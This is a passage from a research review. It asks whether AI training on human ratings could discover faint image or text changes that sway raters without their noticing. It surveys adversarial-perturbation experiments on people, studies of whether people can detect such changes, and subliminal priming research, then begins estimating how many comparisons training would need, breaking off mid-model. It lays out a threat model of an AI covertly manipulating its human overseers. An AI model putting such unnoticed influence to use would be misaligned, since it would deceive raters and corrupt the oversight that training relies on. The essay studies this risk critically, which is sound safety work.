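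People's choices shifted in the same direction as the networks' in all three experiments. Averaged over the four limits on perturbation size, people followed the perturbation on 53–55% of trials in Experiment 2 and 55–57% in the other two, where guessing would give 50%. The effect grew as the limit increased. At the smallest limit, 2 levels out of 255, people in Experiment 4 followed the perturbation on 52% of trials, while a network not used to make the images followed it on 85.3%.

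The 52% result is probably not due to chance. It rests on about 9,300 choices, if the trials were divided evenly among the budgets, and the other two experiments also found a reliable effect at that budget. Veerabadran and colleagues found no sign that the effect came from a few odd images or from the most visible perturbations. Images that swayed another network more also tended to sway people more, though the correlations were weak, between 0.13 and 0.29.

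It is less clear what people were responding to. Each pair of classes in Experiment 4 combined an animal with a manufactured object: sheep and chair, dog and bottle, cat and truck, and elephant and clock. A general impression of soft, rounded texture or hard, straight edges could therefore produce the result without anything specifically cat-like. A fifth experiment also suggests that edges matter. It compared perturbations from a conventional type of network with those from a newer type, which relates distant parts of an image to each other. People more often picked the newer type's images as looking like the target. Those perturbations followed the image's edges more closely, and on individual trials people tended to choose the version with the stronger edges. The worry about ratings is much the same whether such a cue is deep or superficial, provided that it changes people's choices.

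### Robust networks find much stronger changes

A robust network is one that researchers have trained on adversarial perturbations until small ones no longer change its answers. It does not respond to most of the faint patterns that fool ordinary networks, so a perturbation usually has to look more like the target to change its answer. This makes robust networks better for finding image changes that also affect people.

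Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, used robust networks in this way. They recruited 119 people online, showed each image for 200 milliseconds, and asked which of nine kinds of animal it contained. They measured the budget in the L2 norm, with colour values from 0 to 1, and concentrated on budgets up to 30. Two typical photographs in their collection are about 130 apart by this measure. Random noise up to size 30 raised people's error rate only from 11.6% to 13.4%, according to the supplement, *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*.

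Computed changes of the same size had a large effect. When the aim was to stop people from naming the original animal, about 90% of answers changed. When the aim was to make people choose a specific other animal, they did so 60% of the time, against about 11% for guessing. The method also worked on arbitrary pictures from the internet and social media, with a 55% success rate. With a budget of 20, the disruption was about the same whether people viewed the images for 200 or 800 milliseconds. Changes computed with an ordinary network of the same design did not make people more likely to choose the target.

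That last result seems to contradict Veerabadran and colleagues, who found an effect using ordinary networks. The difference between the tasks probably explains this. Gaziv and colleagues asked people to name a clear picture, while Veerabadran and colleagues asked them to choose between two nearly identical pictures of, say, an omelette. A change too weak to make people call a dog a cat can still affect that choice.

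### Putting the budgets on one scale

An L2 budget of 30 sounds nothing like an L-infinity budget of 16, but the two are close. If all $N$ colour values in an image change by the full $\epsilon$ levels, then on the scale from 0 to 1 the L2 norm of the change is

$$\lVert \delta \rVert_2 = \frac{\epsilon}{255}\sqrt{N}$$

where $\delta$ is the perturbation. For a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels, $\sqrt{N}$ is about 443. A budget of 2 therefore allows an L2 norm of at most 3.5, and a budget of 16 allows at most about 28. In the other direction, an L2 budget of 30 on the slightly smaller images that Gaziv and colleagues used works out at an average change of about 20 levels per colour value. (The average here is the root mean square.) The change can also be much larger in places, because an L2 budget lets the computer save on the background and spend on the animal's face.

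| Experiment | Budget | Change per colour value, out of 255 | Viewing time | Effect on people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Elsayed and colleagues | ε = 32 | up to 32 | 63–71 ms | 4–9 points more mistakes than with the flipped control |
| Veerabadran and colleagues, Experiment 4 | ε = 2 | up to 2 | unlimited | 52% follow the perturbation (chance 50%) |
| Veerabadran and colleagues, Experiment 4 | ε = 2 to 16, averaged | up to 16 | unlimited | 55–57% follow it (chance 50%) |
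| Gaziv and colleagues | L2 = 9 | about 6 on average | 200 ms | just over 10% name the target animal |
| Gaziv and colleagues | L2 = 30 | about 20 on average | 200 ms | about 60% name the target animal |

The targeted effect first passed 10% in the row for an L2 budget of 9. The effect is real, because people looking at a clean picture pick any particular wrong animal less than 2% of the time. But a budget of 9 is about three times what $\epsilon = 2$ would allow on images of that size. The dramatic results therefore come from changes larger than any in Veerabadran and colleagues' tie-breaking experiments. For very faint changes, the evidence consists of small shifts in near-ties.

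It is also debatable whether the large changes fool anyone. If most people see a crab in what used to be a picture of a dog, the new picture arguably does show something like a crab, and a rater who reports one is describing what is on the screen. This makes it a poor example of an unnoticed stimulus. Elsayed and colleagues considered whether a perturbation might turn the picture into one that truly belongs to another class, and they kept theirs small enough to rule this out.

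### Whether people can see the changes

To show that unnoticed changes can sway people, an experiment has to find that altered images shift choices while people do no better than chance at telling them from untouched ones. None of these experiments established that its participants did this poorly at telling the images apart, so the best evidence on detection comes from other studies.

The largest study is a survey in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), in which 330 people each looked at 50 bird photographs and judged whether each one had been perturbed. People did poorly at perturbation budgets of 1 and 2, but they spotted a majority of the altered images at a budget of 4 and more than 80% at 8. On this evidence, only the smallest budget that Veerabadran and colleagues used could plausibly be invisible.

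Other methods make changes that are harder to see. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), people who knew to look for perturbations caught only 42% of altered images at a budget of 16, and 27.4% at a budget of 8. Part of the gap between the two studies may come from how willing people were to say "altered", since four fifths of the images in the bird survey were altered, but only half of those in the 2026 test. The attack method also matters. In a second test at a budget of 16, people saw equal numbers of images from four attack methods and picked the half that looked most altered. They picked 84% of the images from the most obvious method and about 30% of those from the two subtlest.

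Some researchers rely on image-quality formulas instead of testing people. *Enhancing Adversarial Defense via Brain Activity Integration Without Adversarial Examples* treats changes of at most 2 levels as invisible because they pass two standard limits. One limit is a signal-to-noise ratio above 40 decibels, but any change that small has a ratio of at least 42, so passing gives no information about a particular pattern. In *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes*, McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025) ran a small pilot test on people and found that an L2 change of 5 was below the threshold for detecting noise. However, people can often still do better than chance somewhat below a threshold.

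Changes within a budget can also alter what people see in a picture. In *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025), perturbations within a budget of 8, computed against a network that resembles human vision more closely than most, turned a house into what people overwhelmingly called a road, and a sea into a mountain. Researchers commonly assume that people will still see the original object at that budget.

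Choosing correctly on 52% of forced choices corresponds to a d′ of only about 0.07, and a survey in which people do poorly cannot show that their ability to detect the changes is below that level. Testing this would require showing the same people an altered and an untouched version side by side, with unlimited time, and asking which is which, over at least as many trials as the original experiment used. Nobody seems to have published such a test. The people in Experiment 4 may have been unable to see the changes, or they may have seen a faint texture and not known what to make of it. In the second case, they would have seen the changes without noticing their influence.

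### How far people and networks agree

Sceptics doubt that people and networks have much in common. The dispute began with *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019), which mostly used "fooling images", abstract patterns or coloured static that a network confidently labels as familiar objects. Asked to guess the network's label, people picked it over a random alternative 74% of the time. When they had 48 labels to choose from, about 90% of participants still agreed with the network more often than chance.

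Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed those data and found the agreement much weaker than it looked. Someone choosing among 48 labels for 48 images would match the network once on average by chance. Zhou and Firestone counted everyone with two or more matches, plus half of those with exactly one, as agreeing with the network, so 45% of people choosing at random would count as agreeing. The average participant matched the network on about 10% of images, and none of the 335 participants matched it on half.

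Dujmović and colleagues then changed the alternative labels people could choose from. One image showed a glowing orange curve that the network called a volcano. "Volcano" is an easy guess among random labels, so they offered it alongside lighter, missile and table lamp, which have a similar look. Agreement with the network fell from 49.8% with random labels to 28.5% with the competing ones, where guessing would give 25%. They also made new static-like images, on which agreement was exactly at chance. Even images that fooled at least nine of ten networks did not fool people when the alternatives were well chosen, so images that transfer between networks will not necessarily transfer to people.

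These images are large, visible patterns, unlike those in the tie-breaking experiments, and in most of the tests people were asked to guess how a machine would label them. Dujmović and colleagues accept that Elsayed and colleagues found a real effect on photographs, but stress that it is small. Their criticism applies to claims that networks see as people do, but much less to the claim that a network can help someone find a change that shifts human choices.

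Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) challenged robust networks in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. They used an image generator to produce 1,008 pictures on which pairs of robust networks confidently disagreed, with one labeling a picture a lion, for example, and the other a race car. Sixty people then chose between the two labels. The four networks matched people's choices on only 48.6–51.3% of trials, while the majority choice of the other people who saw the same picture matched them on 85–87%.

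The first of those figures is weaker evidence against the networks than it looks, because the two networks always disagreed. Each human answer had to match exactly one of them, so the average over the four networks could only be 50%. One network could still have matched people far more often than the others, but none did. A more informative comparison used 17 other robust networks that had not been used to make the pictures. They matched people on 60.7–73.2% of trials. Two people looking at the same picture agreed 81.3% of the time, while one of these networks and one person agreed 67.3% of the time. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* reports a similar gap with monkeys. Robust networks' decisions had a correlation of 0.69 with each other but only 0.27 with activity in the visual cortex of macaques, slightly lower than ordinary networks'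 correlation with that activity.

So robust networks are an unreliable guide to human vision in general, but they can still be used to find many image changes that work on people. These findings are consistent because robust training only constrains how a network responds to small changes to natural photographs. Gaziv and colleagues worked near such photographs, while Reznik and colleagues deliberately searched beyond them. An imperfect guide is good enough for anyone looking for images that sway people, because they can discard the ones that fail.

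### Steering neurons in monkeys

Some researchers target neural responses rather than people's answers. Yuan, Xiao and Livingstone trained a network to predict the responses of face-selective neurons in macaques, then used it to alter human faces towards other categories. Both monkeys and people responded as predicted, although the changes were easy to see. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, found that neurons in the monkey visual system are sensitive to small computed changes to images.

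The most precise results so far come from Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*. On the first day, they recorded from about ten sites in a macaque's inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the brain's object-recognition pathway. Overnight, they fitted a robust network to the recordings and used it to alter new photographs. On the second day, they showed the monkey the original and altered photographs. Across several experiments, the altered images shifted activity in the chosen direction by about 2.7 standard deviations, compared with a site's full normal range of about 4, and affected other directions much less. The network had predicted even larger shifts.

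The changes were nearly imperceptible to the researchers. They did not test whether the altered images changed what the monkeys perceived or did, and they suggest that many different states of these neurons may correspond to the same perception. A large change in neural activity may therefore make no difference to a choice. The researchers also looked for a single pattern that would work when added to any photograph, but their model predicted that such a pattern would have no net effect, so the pattern had to be computed separately for each image. If the same holds for people, an image generator could not learn one pattern and add it to every output.

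Other work in 2025 and 2026 has improved the tools for controlling neurons. Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Feature accentuation along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, compared how well an ordinary and a robust network could control neurons through images. Reznik and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by the same group as showing stronger control with robust networks. *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium* (2025) describes a larger comparison, with five macaques and ten networks. *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior* (2025) used a network to choose where to stimulate the visual cortex of two monkeys with electrodes, and the stimulation shifted their visual choices, though fading signal quality prevented thorough testing. No one has yet shown that a nearly invisible image change steers a monkey's neurons and, through them, its decisions.

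### From naming objects to rating quality

For images, the first premise has fairly good support if it means that people don't notice the influence on their choices. Very faint changes shift those choices in a direction that a computer picked in advance, and people have no obvious way to know why one omelette seems more cat-like than another. If the premise means that people don't notice the changes themselves, it remains plausible but unproven, because we lack a test of whether people can detect them.

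The second premise, that these changes can also sway ratings of quality, has almost no direct support. In every experiment on people described here, participants judged what an object was or which class it resembled, and most of the experiments depended on removing other reasons to choose one answer over another. When Veerabadran and colleagues had participants classify single altered images, the participants made relatively few mistakes, even with a perturbation budget of 16. When a rater compares two outputs from an image generator, the pictures usually differ in composition, realism and fit to the prompt, and these differences are far larger than any perturbation.

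The Bradley–Terry formula gives a rough idea of how much this matters. If 95.3% of raters would already choose one output over another, adding a feature that wins 52% of otherwise equal comparisons raises that to only 95.6%. This assumes that a perturbation adds a fixed amount to the reward whatever else is in the picture, which nobody has tested, and raters with a real reason to choose one output might well ignore the perturbation. Still, a developer who collects millions of comparisons will have many close ones, and Veerabadran and colleagues likewise point out that an effect too weak to matter for one person can be dependable across a population.

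They also left open whether perturbations could move judgments that have nothing to do with what an object is. A perturbation that made a politician's photograph look more trustworthy would be harmful, unlike one that made it look slightly more like a cat. The nearest later work is probably *Subjective Face Transform using Human First Impressions* (2023), which used an image generator to alter how trustworthy, dominant or attractive a face looks and checked the results with 54 people. These edits visibly reshape the face, with no limit keeping the pixel changes small. No published experiment appears to have tested whether a faint perturbation can make a face look more trustworthy, or make people rate a picture as better.

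## What experiments on subliminal influence show

For more than a century, psychologists have tested whether things people do not notice can influence them, mostly by flashing words too briefly to read. In 1898, Boris Sidis reported one of the earliest experiments, in which people guessed the letters and numbers on cards better than chance, even though they said the cards were too far away to make out. Many later experiments found that a word people say they didn't see can speed up or slow down their reaction to the next word. Researchers still argue about whether those people really saw nothing. Some experiments also measured preferences and choices, but the evidence that such words change anyone's choices is weak.

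### Popcorn and self-help tapes

On 12 September 1957, the market researcher James Vicary held a press conference about an experiment he said he had run that summer in a cinema in Fort Lee, New Jersey. According to Scientific American's *How Advertisements Manipulate Behavior*, he claimed to have flashed "Eat popcorn" and "Drink Coca-Cola" on the screen for three milliseconds every five seconds during showings of *Picnic*. Discover's *Whatever Happened to Subliminal Advertising* puts each flash at a 3,000th of a second, about a tenth as long. Vicary said popcorn sales rose by 57.7% and Coca-Cola sales by 18.1%.

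In 1962 Vicary admitted to the magazine *Advertising Age* that he had collected too little data to mean anything. The psychologist Lynn Huestegge calls Vicary's results fabricated in *Effects of subliminal brand priming on subsequent consumer choice* and notes that they nevertheless affected legislation in several states. The results are not evidence for or against the effectiveness of subliminal advertising.

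*Double-Blind Tests of Subliminal Self-Help Audiotapes* (Greenwald, Spangenberg, Pratkanis and colleagues, 1991) tested commercial audiotapes with spoken messages too faint to hear. The companies selling the tapes said they would improve memory or raise self-esteem. The researchers recruited 237 people who wanted one of these benefits and had them use a tape for a month as its maker recommended. The label and the content were varied independently, so some people with a "memory" tape were really listening to a self-esteem tape, and vice versa. Neither the participants nor the experimenters who dealt with them knew which tape was which.

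Neither kind of tape had its claimed effect. Participants' memory and self-esteem scores improved somewhat over the month whichever tape they used, and the researchers attributed this to a placebo effect. More than a third of the participants believed they had improved in the area named on their tape's label.

This null result covers only the tapes on sale. Even if speech too faint to notice can sometimes influence people, a tape would fail if its manufacturer buried the speech so deeply that the ear could extract nothing from it. The mistaken beliefs matter more for ratings, because they show that people relied on their expectations to judge what had affected them. A rater's own account of why they preferred an answer is therefore poor evidence about the cause.

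### How masked priming works

Most laboratory work on unseen words uses masked priming. An experimenter flashes a word (the prime), covers it with a meaningless pattern (the mask), and then shows a second, clearly visible word (the target) that the participant must respond to. Without the mask, people could easily read the prime even though it appears only briefly.

Greenwald, Draine and Abrams (1996), in *Three Cognitive Markers of Unconscious Semantic Activation*, ran a typical trial like this:

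1. A row of random consonants appeared for 100 milliseconds.
2. The prime, such as "happy", replaced it for 17, 33 or 50 milliseconds.
3. Another row of consonants covered the prime for at least 17 milliseconds.
4. The target appeared, such as "bomb", and the person pressed one key if it was pleasant and another if it was unpleasant. Other participants sorted first names into male and female.

If the prime has an effect, people respond faster or make fewer mistakes when the prime and target belong to the same category. To measure how visible the prime was, the same people tried in a separate set of trials to identify something about it, such as whether it was a word or a string of Xs and Gs.

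Earlier experiments had produced weak and unreliable effects, and Greenwald and colleagues mention that many active researchers had unpublished failures to replicate. They improved the method by making participants respond between 383 and 517 milliseconds after the target appeared, while motivated people usually take 550 to 650. Participants made many mistakes at this speed, and the prime affected which mistakes they made.

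To estimate the effect of a completely invisible prime, the researchers plotted each person's priming against how well that person could see the primes, fitted a line, and took its value at zero visibility. This value was above zero at all three prime durations. Two of the estimates were d′ = 0.27 and 0.44. At those values, someone with no preference for either key would press the one that matched the prime on about 55% or 59% of trials, compared with 50% if the prime had no influence. These percentages are close to the range for faint image perturbations.

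The effect of the subliminal primes was very brief. It was strong when the target appeared 67 milliseconds after the start of the prime, but weak once the gap exceeded 100 milliseconds. Visible primes worked just as well at 400 milliseconds. Almost all earlier studies had used gaps of more than 250 milliseconds, which may explain why they had so much trouble finding an effect.

Visible primes had less influence when the prime and target on the previous trial had disagreed, as if people had learned to trust the primes less. Masked primes showed no such effect. Greenwald and colleagues suggest that the mask interrupts the word's transfer from a short-lived sensory store into working memory, so its meaning is active only briefly.

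The effect also depends on attention. In three experiments on comparing numbers, Naccache, Blandin and Dehaene (2002) found that masked primes worked only when people were concentrating at the moment the prime and target appeared.

### Prepared responses explain much of the effect

The most thorough summary of the early literature is *Mechanisms of Masked Priming* by Van den Bussche, Van den Noortgate and Reynvoet (2009). They screened 749 studies and kept 54, 8 of them unpublished. In some of the 54 studies, participants sorted targets into categories, such as numbers above or below 5. In others, participants decided whether a string of letters was a word, or read a word aloud.

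The researchers measured priming in each study by dividing the average difference in response time between mismatched and matched trials by the standard deviation of that difference across people. If people responded an average of 10 milliseconds faster on matched trials, with a standard deviation of 12.5 milliseconds, the result would be 0.80, which was the average for sorting tasks. If the differences follow a bell curve, a score of 0.80 means that about 79% of people responded faster on matched trials. The prime could still have had little effect on any one response. The sorting experiments averaged 485 trials, and averaging over that many can make a difference of a few milliseconds easy to detect.

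| Conditions | Average effect |
| --- | --- |
| Sorting into categories, all conditions | 0.80 |
| Primes that also appeared as targets | 1.08 |
| Primes that never appeared as targets | 0.57 |
| Small categories, such as numbers or months | 1.09 |
| Large categories, such as animals | 0.38 |
| Word decisions and reading aloud, all conditions | 0.47 |
| The same tasks, published conditions | 0.50 |
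| The same tasks, unpublished conditions | 0.22 (not reliably above zero) |

Primes worked best when they also appeared as targets. Someone who has pressed the left key for "1" dozens of times may start to press it whenever a "1" flashes, without processing what the number means. Primes from small categories also work better, because people can prepare a response to every member.

In *Parts Outweigh the Whole (Word) in Unconscious Analysis of Meaning*, Abrams and Greenwald showed that this processing can be shallow. After people had repeatedly sorted "angel" and "warm" as pleasant, the meaningless string "anrm" worked as a pleasant prime. They were reacting to fragments of words they had already classified.

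Van den Bussche and colleagues nevertheless conclude that people can process the meaning of a masked word, because the effect persisted with new primes and large categories. They also argue that when people decide whether letters form a word, or read a word aloud, related and unrelated primes call for the same response, so a prepared response can't explain an advantage for related primes. But these are the studies that show signs of publication bias, since smaller ones reported larger effects. Those signs disappeared when the researchers kept only the unpublished conditions and those published after 1998. Only 4 of the 68 conditions in these studies included a d′ measure of how visible the primes were.

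### Thirst and brand names

Pressing a key slightly faster is very different from preferring one thing to another. A few experiments have tested whether subliminal cues can also change preferences, and nearly all of them involve drinks.

In *Subliminal priming and persuasion* (2002), Strahan, Spencer and Zanna flashed words related to thirst. The words affected people's behaviour and made a drink advertisement more persuasive, but only when people were already thirsty. In a third study, words related to sadness made a relevant advertisement more persuasive to people who expected to meet another person. Judging these advertisements is closer to rating a model's outputs than anything in the masked priming literature, because people were evaluating something they could see and read at leisure.

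In 2006 Karremans, Stroebe and Claus tested Vicary's idea with a brand name. Participants did a visual detection task during which "Lipton Ice" flashed 25 times. A control group saw "Npeic Tol", a meaningless string of the same letters. Everyone then chose between Lipton Ice and Spa Rood, a common mineral water. People who had seen the brand name were more likely to choose it, provided they were thirsty. A second experiment made some participants thirsty beforehand and found the same pattern.

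Other teams reported similar results over the following years, again only in people who had a matching need. *Warning* (2013) reproduced the effect on people's choice of brand and found that it shrank when the researchers told participants that the study contained subliminal advertisements. The warning may have worked, even though participants could not see the stimulus, because people who expect to be manipulated stop trusting a sudden inclination, whatever caused it.

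Huestegge presented an attempted replication in 2024. In the first experiment, 230 participants, only some of whom had been made thirsty, saw either a well-known drink brand or a comparable non-word. Some of the results hinted at an effect. In the second, the researchers made all 146 participants as thirsty as possible and found no effect on what they chose. Huestegge concludes that the data do not support subliminal effects of brand names on consumer decisions.

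One choice per person is very little data. If Huestegge split the 146 participants evenly, the second experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a shift from 50% to about 72%, but it would usually have missed a shift to 55%. Detecting a shift to 60% with the same reliability takes nearly 800 people. The original positive results may overstate the effect, because small experiments that reach significance tend to overestimate it.

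The positive results are also hard to reconcile with how briefly the effects of masked priming last. If the meaning of an unseen word fades within a tenth of a second, it should not influence a choice made after the task. Perhaps the effects of 25 repetitions add up, or an existing need keeps the idea active. Nobody has established either explanation, and some of the positive results may be false.

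### Selecting "unaware" people after the fact

Masks hide primes from some people better than from others. Many researchers therefore test after the experiment how well each participant could see the primes, and analyse only those who scored at or below chance. If these people still show priming, the priming looks unconscious. Shanks (2016), in *Regressive research*, argues that this procedure will produce apparently unconscious effects even where none exist.

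Suppose 100 people all see the primes just well enough to identify 60% of them in the long run. Each takes a 20-trial awareness test on which guessing gives 50%. About 24 of them will get 10 or fewer right through bad luck alone. If a researcher keeps only these 24, their average score will be about 46%, which looks like complete unawareness. But they see the primes as well as everyone else does, and would average about 60% on a second test. This is an example of regression to the mean, in which people picked for an extreme score usually score closer to the average next time because luck contributed to the first score. Any priming they show could therefore come from primes they partly saw.

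In practice people also differ in how well they see. Rothkirch, Shanks and Hesselmann (2022), in *The Pervasive Problem of Post Hoc Data Selection*, give a formula for the true average awareness of a selected group:

$$A_{\text{true}} = A_{\text{all}} - r\,(A_{\text{all}} - A_{\text{selected}})$$

Here $A_{\text{all}}$ is the average score of all participants, $A_{\text{selected}}$ is the average score of those the researcher kept, and $r$ is the reliability of the test, meaning the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. With averages of 60% and 46%, the selected group's true average is 46% if the test is perfectly reliable ($r = 1$), 53% if $r = 0.5$, and 60% if $r = 0$, as in the example above. In a simulation by Rothkirch and colleagues with a very noisy test, 18 of 50 people scored below chance, and 14 of them could really see the primes.

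Shanks simulated 200 people whose priming and awareness both depended on a single quantity $S$, how much they had perceived:

$$\text{priming} = 100\,S + 30\,e_1 \qquad\qquad \text{awareness} = 0.3\,S + e_2$$

$S$ averages 1 and varies between people, while $e_1$ and $e_2$ are independent random errors. This model has no unconscious process, because anyone with $S = 0$ has, on average, no awareness and no priming. Yet the simulated people with awareness scores of zero or below averaged 64 milliseconds of priming, compared with 101 for the whole group.

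The best-known target of this criticism is a 2012 paper by Asael Sklar and colleagues, who reported that people could solve simple sums without being aware of them. They had excluded more than half of their participants for being too aware of the sums. Sklar, Goldstein and Hassin replied in *Regression to the Mean Does Not Explain Away Nonconscious Processing* (2021) that Shanks had overestimated the artefact. They pointed out that their awareness test was reliable, and said that regression to the mean could not inflate the effect much where awareness and performance were uncorrelated.

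Rothkirch and colleagues agree that the bias is negligible when the test is reliable. They deny that the correlation matters, because the procedure distorts the measured awareness, not the measured priming, so a real effect is attributed to people wrongly described as unaware. They also found that reliability is often poor, about 0.53 in one set of experiments and 0.30 in another. Reliability must approach zero as the primes become truly invisible, because there are then no real differences in awareness to measure. In one of the 2012 experiments on sums, the people kept in the analysis scored 52% on the awareness test, which was reliably above chance even before any correction.

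In *Functional dissociations vs. post-hoc selection* (2025), Schmidt, Lee and Wolkersdorfer extend the criticism to experiments that drop individual trials on which people report seeing something. They show that the remaining trials can still come from people with an "uncomfortably high" ability to tell the stimuli apart.

The simplest remedy is to avoid selection by adjusting the brightness or the mask until the whole group performs at chance. Where this isn't possible, there are several corrections. Shanks proposed checking whether the selected people show more priming than regression to the mean predicts. Leganes-Fonteneau, Scott and colleagues (2021), in *Avoiding pitfalls*, use Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses fit the data. Their method counts a person as unaware only if the scores favour the hypothesis that the person has no knowledge, so an inconclusive test is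 not enough. Yaron, Zeevi and colleagues (2023), in *Progressing, not regressing*, accept that no claim of unconscious processing is convincing unless it deals with the problem. They found large errors in the field's awareness tests and offer a new statistical solution.

### Comparing a significant effect with a non-significant one

Even without selection, the usual argument for unconscious processing has a gap. Researchers find that priming is statistically significant but that performance on the awareness test is not significantly better than chance, and they conclude that the prime influenced people who couldn't see it. Meyen and colleagues argued in 2022 that this conclusion does not follow, because the two tests may differ only in how precisely they measure.

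Suppose that matched primes speed people up by 10 milliseconds on average, while each person's response times vary by 100 milliseconds from trial to trial. With 20 people and 400 trials each, the average difference is known to within about 2 milliseconds, so a 10-millisecond effect is highly significant. But someone guessing from a single response time whether the prime had matched would be right just 52% of the time. Now suppose the same 20 people try to identify the prime directly, with 50 trials each, and are also right 52% of the time. With only 1,000 answers, that could easily be luck. Only the first test is significant, even though the response times and the direct answers contain equally little information about the prime.

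A fair comparison would put both results on the same scale and test whether the prime affects responses more than people can consciously report. The same problem arises with the faintest image perturbations.

Weak awareness tests seem to be common. Shanks describes an analysis of 67 experiments on implicit learning, in which people get faster at searching displays that are repeated, though they aren't told about the repetition. None of the 67 experiments found significant awareness, but the pooled data showed that participants had some. The average test had only about a 20% chance of detecting that much awareness.

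Greenwald and colleagues estimated priming at zero visibility from a fitted line, which avoids selecting participants or relying on a non-significant test. However, random error in the visibility scores flattens the line, which raises the estimate at zero if most people could see the primes a little. Fitting a straight line to a curved relationship can also produce a false effect, though their 1996 paper fitted curves as well. Greenwald and Draine (1998) answered five objections of this kind and maintained that the effect was genuine. Van den Bussche and colleagues took a similar approach across studies and estimated an effect of 0.44 for sorting tasks with completely invisible primes, about half the overall average.

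According to *The Challenge of Inferring Unconscious Mental Processes*, researchers have, with few exceptions, paid very little attention to whether such methods of inference are adequate. So although masked words clearly affect quick responses, researchers still dispute how much of the effect, if any, remains when detection is exactly at chance. It is therefore hard to demonstrate that a stimulus went strictly unnoticed, even in the laboratory task designed for the purpose.

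### Priming with words people can see

A chatbot's answer stays on the screen for as long as the rater wants to read it, so it contains nothing like a masked prime. The closer comparison is behavioural priming, in which people read visible words and then behave differently without knowing why. A similar effect on ratings would be an unnoticed influence.

In the most famous example, from 1996, students rearranged scrambled sentences, and those whose sentences contained words associated with old age then walked more slowly down a corridor. In 2012 researchers in Brussels repeated the experiment with 120 people, timing them with infrared sensors instead of a stopwatch, and found no slowing. In a further experiment, people walked more slowly only when the experimenters had been led to expect it, which suggests that the experimenters were unintentionally giving them cues.

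In another well-known experiment, people answered more trivia questions correctly after thinking about professors than after thinking about football hooligans. In 2018 a joint project repeated the experiment in 23 laboratories with almost 4,500 people. The two groups' scores differed by only 0.14 percentage points.

Two meta-analyses nevertheless report that the effect is real on average. Weingarten and colleagues (2016) combined 133 studies that exposed people to words incidentally and then measured their behavior, and estimated an average effect of about 0.35 standard deviations. Dai and colleagues (2023) combined 351 studies and estimated 0.37. Both teams checked for publication bias and concluded that it did not explain the result.

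These averages are hard to reconcile with the large replications. Statistical corrections for publication bias depend on assumptions about which results went unpublished, and they can't remove errors within the studies, such as bias from experimenters who know the expected result. The large replications avoid these problems but tested only a few famous effects, which may have been unusually fragile. It is reasonable to believe that some visible words slightly influence some behaviour, but not to rely on any particular example that a large study hasn't confirmed.

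Failed replications of these effects are evidence against one mechanism, in which a word triggers behaviour related to its meaning. A confident tone or a pleasant layout could affect a rating in other ways, so the failures don't show that raters know what sways them.

### From reaction times to ratings

Masked priming would have very little effect in a normal rating job. The effect lasts about a tenth of a second, while even the contractors who compared short clips of simulated robots took three to five seconds to choose. It also requires attention at the right moment, and is strongest when people have already practised a response to the flashed item. Raters respond with "the left one is better" or "the right one is better", and they would not normally have practised linking either response to anything flashed inside an answer.

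Video is the only kind of output that could reproduce the laboratory conditions. At 24 frames a second, a single frame lasts 42 milliseconds, the average duration of a prime in the sorting experiments. The frames that follow would mask it. But raters usually judge a clip after it ends, and a developer could find a stray frame by stepping through the file.

Unlike a masked word, a faint perturbation in a still image remains in view while the rater decides, so the rapid fading of a masked word's effect is not evidence against the results on images. Masked priming studies also lend those results little support, because a glimpsed word and a faint texture probably affect people through different processes.

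The experiments on drinks, if they hold up, suggest that subliminal influence works only on people who already have a relevant motive. Contractors who compare answers to other people's questions have fewer such motives than users who rate answers to their own, and few overall, so the effect would be more likely with live feedback.

All of these studies used stimuli that psychologists picked by hand. Greenwald and colleagues gave each participant 50 primes per task, chosen for their obvious meaning, and nobody searched for the ones that worked best. We therefore can't infer from the weak effects how strong the best possible stimulus would be. In the image experiments, for example, random noise barely affected people's answers, while a computed pattern of the same overall size changed about 90% of them.

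That comparison doesn't show that a better masked word exists. The computed patterns were large enough to make a picture look like a different animal, and the researchers needed a network's gradients to find them. The limits of masked priming may also have little to do with the choice of word. If the mask cuts off processing before the word reaches working memory, every word will fade equally fast, however it was chosen. An experimenter could test this by letting an algorithm choose each new prime based on how far earlier ones shifted people's responses, but none of these experiments did.

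## Whether training could find an influence that raters cannot notice

The third premise is that if some change to an output sways raters without their noticing, training can find that change from the raters' noisy choices alone. The number of choices needed depends on the size of the effect and, even more, on how many possible changes training has to search through.

### Testing a feature that someone has singled out

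In the easiest case somebody already suspects a particular feature, such as a slightly warmer colour tone. If outputs with the feature win a share $p$ of comparisons against otherwise equal ones, showing that $p$ differs from 50% takes about

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 \times 0.5 + 0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p - 0.5}\right)^2$$

comparisons. The 1.96 keeps false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. A feature that wins 52% of the time needs about 4,900 comparisons, and one that wins 60% needs fewer than 200. Halving the effect roughly quadruples the cost.

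Noise can push training in the wrong direction even though the algorithm doesn't run significance tests. If a feature would win 52% of comparisons in the long run but only 100 comparisons bear on it, there is nearly a one-in-three chance that it loses more of them than it wins, and training then pushes the policy away from it.

Still, 4,900 comparisons is a small number for a developer. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained an image reward model on about 5 million votes from Arena, a website where people compare two images without knowing which models made them. That many votes would be enough to test about a thousand faint features one at a time, and more if a single vote counts towards several.

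### Searching without a candidate

Training normally starts with no particular feature in mind. A simple model shows what the search then costs. A rater sees the same image twice, once with a small change added. The change consists of $D$ numbers, such as an adjustment to each colour value, and every change has the same overall size, which counts as 1. One pattern of adjustments, $w$, sways raters more than any other, and images with that pattern win a share $0.5 + \delta$ of comparisons. For any other pattern $u$, the model assumes

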